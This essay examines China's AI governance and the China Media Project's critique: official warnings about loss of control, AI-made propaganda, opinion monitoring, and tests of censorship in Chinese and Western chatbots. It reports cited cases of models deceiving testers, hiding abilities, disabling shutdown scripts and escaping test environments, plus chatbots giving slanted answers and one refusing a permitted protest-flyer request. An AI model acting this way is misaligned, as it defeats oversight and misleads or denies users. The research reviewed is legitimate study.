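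Sheehan is more careful about motives than readers of CMP's criticism might think. When China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a 2023 summit in Britain, he noted that Beijing gave up nothing by signing and secured its place in international talks. He also quotes a saying popular with Chinese policy advisers, that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

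CMP has moved a little closer to his view. In December 2025 Colville wrote that some Chinese scientists "may seem genuinely motivated" to cooperate on safety. Two months later, *Guided Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, called it "beyond question" that influential scientists take the risks of superintelligence seriously. But CMP doubts that the government shares the scientists' priorities or would let them challenge its own.

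*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements, does little to settle this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published it in April and updated it in October. It quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning of "reckless competition" at Davos, and China's ambassador telling the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button". But almost every government statement in the collection comes from a summit, a diplomatic initiative or a speech to an international audience. CMP's theory is that Chinese officials talk about catastrophe to impress foreigners, so quotations from Davos and the United Nations are weak evidence against it.

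The exception is a passage in version 3.0 of the framework, which TC260 drafted under the CAC's guidance and released on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Chinese text of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its development will outrun human control. Its list of risks includes models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and broke out of test environments into real systems.

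CMP's complaint that officials mention catastrophe without saying what they mean by it is therefore out of date. CMP's view of their priorities still holds, because TC260 also calls promoting innovation and development the "first task".

On the same day, the foreign ministry took a very different tone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay proposing to slow AI development and tighten chip controls on China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering" and that the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang think the officials were reacting mainly to what Amodei said about China. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them privately that they were increasingly worried and interested in a slowdown.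 If the Party discussed extreme risks mainly to win over foreign safety researchers, it would have been strange to publicly criticize one of those researchers' most prominent allies in this way.

### The warning in Qiushi

The strongest evidence against CMP's claim about foreign audiences is an essay on global AI governance, signed Qing Yuan, that Qiushi published on 16 November 2026. The essay told the journal's readers that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website republished the first part of the essay, including this warning, as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

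*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan calls the Qiushi essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. That caution is sensible, since the essay doesn't carry Xi's name. But Qiushi exists to explain doctrine to Party members, in Chinese. Its editors know that foreigners read it, but they had easier ways to reassure foreigners than telling officials that AI might wipe out humanity.

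The essay does have a diplomatic purpose. Qing Yuan praises the new World AI Cooperation Organization and blames "individual countries" for export controls and forming exclusive clubs. Officials could repeat the essay's lines abroad, so CMP's explanation may be partly right. But a diplomat trying to recruit developing countries could make the whole argument about unequal access to AI without mentioning human extinction.

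Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. They include monitoring, early warning and "red lines", but also room for companies to experiment, and they don't include slowing AI development. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan proposes that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might build trust, but it would do nothing directly about an AI with goals of its own. The essay is good evidence that the Party now allows this fear into its doctrine, but it gives little reason to expect the Party to act on it.

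The same essay also shows how easily political control and concern about extreme risk fit together. A few lines before the warning about survival, Qing Yuan describes fake recordings of politicians and doctored historical footage that stirred up public opinion in several countries. For a Party that regards unguided public opinion as a threat to stability, both the fakes and the threat to survival involve a loss of control. Sheehan and Singer say that the Party fears AI could escape human control and "therefore the party's". A leadership this attached to control has a selfish reason to fear AI that nobody can control, and that fear can be sincere.

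The two concerns don't have equal force in practice. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must satisfy the CAC about the chatbot's political content, while the most detailed official warnings about loss of control are in non-binding frameworks. If the CAC began rejecting models because they might deceive their testers or help someone make a weapon, CMP would have to revise its view of official priorities.

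CMP would still object to the Party's idea of safety even if the Party sincerely feared losing control of AI, because the Party could respond by tightening its own control over what models tell people. CMP sees that as one of the dangers AI safety ought to prevent. Colville points out that the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton counts among AI's catastrophic risks that authoritarian regimes could use it to "manipulate information flows".

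## How is AI meant to guide public opinion, and does it work?

Xi discussed both AI and online opinion on 28 November 2025, at a Politburo study session on governing the internet. According to Xinhua's readout, he wanted "positive voices" to shape cyberspace. He told officials to tailor ideological education to different audiences and to push online platforms and self-published news accounts to become "spreaders of positive energy".

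Xi mentioned AI in a single sentence near the end, saying it brought "new challenges" for governing the internet but also "supporting conditions". CSET, which translated the readout, thinks he sees AI as more of an "enabler" of the Party's control over the Chinese internet than a threat to it. This fits his next sentence, which called for more internet technology and more practical uses for it. Xi did not say what AI should do, but the propaganda organisations and companies that CMP has studied use it to produce propaganda, monitor what people are saying and control what chatbots answer.

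### Producing propaganda

Zhongke Wenge is one of a growing number of companies that sell AI tools to the propaganda system. Three researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it, and its shareholders include state funds. In a profile for the China Media Project, Colville reports that the company claims to serve the Central Propaganda Department, the Ministry of Public Security, Xinhua and the People's Daily. The company also claims to have cut production times at news companies by 15 percent, though that figure is part of a sales pitch.

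Colville tried the tools himself, asking in Chinese for an English video script about electric cars from the city of Chongqing that would "impress Americans". He got one with camera shots included. He also made a video with one of the company's AI presenters in under 15 minutes. Chongqing's international communication centre uses these presenters in anti-American explainer videos on its app. Colville found the presenters unsettling, and thought the company was better at increasing the quantity of propaganda than at making it appealing.

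By 2026 state media were also promoting AI as a way to make propaganda more appealing. On 28 and 29 March the CAC co-organised a forum in Zhengzhou about using AI to produce and spread positive energy. Bandurski's article for the China Media Project describes sessions on how a more human touch could help official and corporate messages go viral. The day after the forum, a commentator at People's Daily Online suggested that AI could help with "adding warmth" to such content. Bandurski was struck that nobody seemed worried about accuracy or public trust. The organisers had also invited foreign influencers to explain how living in China had given them a more "authentic" picture of it.

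Qu Yingpu, the editor-in-chief of China Daily, set out the most ambitious version of this plan in an essay for Qiushi. He writes that AI is changing from a "cognitive tool", which helps state media understand foreign audiences, into an "action tool", which can reach those audiences directly. In an article on the essay, the China Media Project (2026) gives an example from China Daily, whose "AI Inspiration Studio" makes quick videos about the news. On 23 January 2026, the White House posted an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump with a penguin in Greenland. China Daily replied the same day with an AI-generated Uncle Sam grinning through a song called "I Don't Care".

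China Daily claims that another of these videos, an attack on Japanese "militarism" from late 2025, had more than 70 million views. Bandurski contrasts this kind of success with an animated video of shark-like torpedoes and android soldiers mobilising against Taiwan, which the Chinese military's Eastern Theater Command made with AI in December 2025. The Global Times and the state broadcasters CCTV and CGTN shared it on three Facebook and YouTube accounts with a combined 133 million followers, where it got fewer than 20,000 likes, or less than one for every 6,000 followers.

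The two figures are not directly comparable. They describe different videos, most people who watch a video don't click "like", and the larger number comes from China Daily's report on its own work. A view also doesn't show that the viewer agreed. Still, the low number of likes is a good reason to doubt that state media can turn a huge following into enthusiasm.

Bandurski blames political caution. Qu himself insists that media must keep a "strict hold on the political direction" when they use AI, and Bandurski imagines everyone in the studio asking, "Is this OK?" Such caution probably discourages originality, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. YouTube commenters dismissed the military video as "AI slop", which is a complaint about poor quality as much as caution. The singing Uncle Sam also suggests that editors can be fast and irreverent when the target is American.

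Caution is less of a problem in domestic propaganda, where officials need the exact wording. Modern Diplomacy's *China’s Xinhua to Invest in AI Tool to Promote Xi Jinping’s Ideology* reports that Xinhua's website company plans to spend more than 1.1 billion yuan (about $162 million) on Xinhua Yudian, an AI assistant for studying and spreading Xi's political thought. The assistant will draw on a state-controlled database, and students, officials and professionals will be able to use it to check quotations.

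An earlier tool shows why Xinhua might want such tight control. In late 2024 Colville tested Easy Write, a People's Daily platform that generates articles and speeches from the newspaper's archive and Xi's own speeches. It explained a Party slogan well, but it also made up a Xi speech called "My Favorite Cat" when he asked for one, and the text soon changed subject to pandas. People's Daily staff have lost their jobs over mistakes in Party wording, so an assistant that invents remarks by Xi is a serious risk for whoever runs it.

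### Monitoring opinion

Zhongke Wenge also monitors opinion. It collects material from media and prominent people in 42 languages, warns clients when foreign opinion about China shifts and recommends how to respond. It built a "People's Public Opinion Cloud" with the People's Daily, which says local police have used the system to spot "sensitive data" and trace its source. *Guided Intelligence* adds that the search company Baidu is using AI models to help monitor public opinion for the military.

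Outsiders can't easily tell how well these systems work, but Colville got access to AIGC-X, a program from a People's Daily laboratory that is supposed to detect AI-generated content with 90 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged his photograph of a path near his home. It also flagged paragraphs from a CMP article, but according to the small print, the program only works on Chinese text.

Censorship programs learn from examples of forbidden speech, but the more harshly a government punishes such speech, the fewer examples people produce, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026). Those who still speak out invent puns and code words that are missing from the programs' training examples. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, takes hope from this "authoritarian data problem" and expects human censors to remain necessary.

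He may be too hopeful about the puns. In August 2025, people in China got around censorship of events in the city of Jiangyou by writing "soy sauce", which sounds similar in Chinese. When CMP used the pun with two Chinese chatbots, both interpreted it correctly. This was a gap in the chatbots' controls, but a model that can decode a pun for a user could presumably do the same for a censor.

### Chatbots inside China

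The events in Jiangyou began with a filmed case of teenage bullying. Residents protested against the official response, and police beat them with truncheons. The microblogging site Weibo was refusing searches about it by 5 August. Colville then asked the chatbots on Chinese companies' own websites, and described the results for the China Media Project:

- Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 refused to discuss the phrase "Jiangyou police".
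- DeepSeek began writing about the protests, then deleted its whole answer.
- Baidu's Ernie instantly displayed what looked like a prepared statement. It said the claim that police had beaten people was inaccurate, because police "maintain social order".
- ByteDance's Doubao gave some information about the bullying but suggested talking about something else.

Companies can react this quickly because they must update their lists of sensitive keywords at least once a week. The lists only work while a user is connected to the company's service. Someone who downloads a model avoids them, though the model will also have no information about recent events.

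The controls were uneven even on the companies' websites. Kimi-K2, which had refused to discuss Jiangyou, gave a detailed account of a driver who had hit a crowd outside a primary school that April. It used articles that had since disappeared from WeChat, China's main messaging app.

### CMP's tests of exported models

What remains in a model after it leaves China matters more to foreigners. *Guided Intelligence* looks at models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and concludes that none was completely free of official guidance. Except with Kimi and NurAI, CMP tested the models without the companies' website controls.

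Colville and colleagues divide the guided answers into two kinds. *Hard propaganda* states the official line briefly and bluntly, for example that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". *Soft propaganda* looks like an ordinary chatbot answer but plays down criticism and stresses the positive. When CMP asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the chatbot gave no figure and praised the government's "swift" response.

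Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model would discuss the Tiananmen massacre, but it often confined criticism of China to one section between official rebuttals. The newer Qwen3 was blunter. In English, it aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang, where human rights groups accuse the government of abusing the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In Thai and Hindi, however, it cited those groups' criticisms. A Japanese company's model built on Qwen2.5 changed its answer about some disputed islands when the China Media Project added their Chinese name to the question.

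Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different answers depending on where CMP used it. The version on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, kept close to the official line on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religion. Moonshot's own international chatbot could search the web and gave balanced answers on some of the same subjects. But when CMP asked the chatbot six times for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, its top recommendation each time was a study tour run by two Chinese universities. One of them has worked with the Xinjiang government on publicity for foreigners. CMP treats the recommendation as soft propaganda, although it could not establish a definite link between the other university and the Xinjiang government. The chatbot could also have recommended the tour because a search engine ranked the tour's web page highly.

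NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims, runs on a DeepSeek model. When CMP asked it in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when CMP mistyped "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. In Malay and Indonesian it described China's international reputation only in positive terms, and it answered questions about Xinjiang with hard propaganda. NurAI is CMP's best example of guidance reaching an audience that China has reason to worry about, since Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs.

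### How much the tests can show

CMP calls its study qualitative, and its examples are better evidence of what these models can do than of how often they do it. The researchers repeated a question three times only if they had "reasonable doubt" about the first answer, even though they acknowledge that DeepSeek sometimes gives propaganda and sometimes a full answer to the same question. They also chose subjects on which they expected the models to guide opinion, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

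The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works to counter foreign influence, paid for the study, and the report ends by recommending more public money for such research. Those are reasons to seek independent confirmation, but CMP published many of its questions and much of its method, so other researchers can check the results.

A more serious weakness is that the methods appendix contains no comparison with non-Chinese models. ChatGPT and Claude appear only once in the case studies, when CMP checks whether they will give out dangerous information. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the evasive answers an American model would also have given.

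CMP's evidence about the models' hidden reasoning also needs careful reading. The researchers wrote the opening of Qwen3's reasoning themselves, including a sentence about remembering its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and the start of a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive". CMP concludes that the model "was instructed" to do this, but the opening sentence had already implied that such rules existed, so Qwen3 could have made them up. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, notes that the same method produced "neutral and objective" rules for the United States, Kenya and Belgium. So Qwen3 does seem to treat China differently, even if the list is not a copy of Alibaba's instructions.

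### What larger studies found

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* provides the comparison that CMP lacks. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for each model. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the American ones less than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

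The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. Differences in training data probably can't either, because refusal rates differed less between Chinese and English prompts to the same model than between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu think government rules are an important cause but say their study can't prove it. The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2025.

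Newer tests have mostly found the same bias. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a test about Taiwan's sovereignty in both Chinese and English. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to see whether they would bring in the Party line on questions unrelated to China, and they often did. Kimi K2.5 answered a question about Australia's view of the international order by praising the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The table gives the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China largely displaced material about the country in question. It excludes questions about Taiwan.

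| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used Claude to score the answers and included no American models for comparison. The lack of American models matters less here than in CMP's study, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a chatbot to praise the Chinese Communist Party when someone asks about Australia.

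The larger studies also correct CMP's picture in some ways. CMP stresses cases where English answers were worse than those in other languages, such as Thai, but CEIAS and Pan and Xu generally found more censorship in Chinese than in English. So did CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, which found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. CAISI called the model "relatively uncensored" in English, which is hard to reconcile with CMP's description of the Hugging Face version. CMP may have picked the few subjects on which Kimi's answers are most guarded, while CAISI averaged over many more.

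The service hosting a model can affect its answers as much as the company that made it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models on sensitive Chinese topics, but a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. CMP also found that answers from a later version of R1 varied between hosting companies. CMP's warning about Chinese models abroad therefore applies to some deployments much more than others.

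### Western models and state media

American models also absorb some Chinese propaganda, without any order from the CAC. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more than 3 million documents in a public training dataset that overlapped heavily with Chinese state-directed news. They also trained an American model, Llama 2, on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government. Almost 80 percent of the time, its answers were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

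Waight and colleagues could not experiment on how commercial models are trained, so they compared the models' answers in two languages. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o's answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84 percent of the time. She also describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but fulfilled all five for one about Trump.

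These results make it harder to tell where soft propaganda comes from. A flattering answer in Chinese may come from Chinese regulation or from the Chinese internet, which the Party has filled with its own material. This second explanation is weaker for CMP's English examples, since answers in English were less favourable than those in Chinese in Waight's comparison. Most of the large studies of Chinese models count refusals, official talking points or sudden changes of subject, which are closer to what CMP calls hard propaganda, so CMP's claims about soft propaganda still rest largely on its own reading of individual answers.

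### Whether readers believe it

All these studies measured what the models wrote, not what readers thought afterwards. Colville and colleagues admit that it is "hard to tell how users will react" when facts and propaganda appear together. Some may accept both and others reject both.

Waight and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI changed people's minds, and CMP cites work on voters. But a chatbot that argues its case through a whole conversation is more likely to persuade someone than one that gives a slanted paragraph about Xinjiang. Hard propaganda may not persuade many people, because someone who asks about Australia and gets a speech about China will probably notice that something is wrong. CMP worries more about soft propaganda because it is more likely to go unnoticed.

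The effect also depends on how many people ask these questions. According to CMP, developers downloaded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 9.5 million times in October and November 2025 and built over 2,800 other models on it. These included a Brazilian legal research platform, whose users may never ask it about Taiwan. Downloads indicate how far guided answers could spread, but they don't measure how many people have read one.

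Censorship inside China can work without persuading anyone. A person who could not search for Jiangyou on Weibo and then got a refusal from Kimi learned nothing from either, whatever they thought of the Party. DeepSeek's disappearing answer may have been less effective, because anyone who saw it vanish knew there was something to hide.
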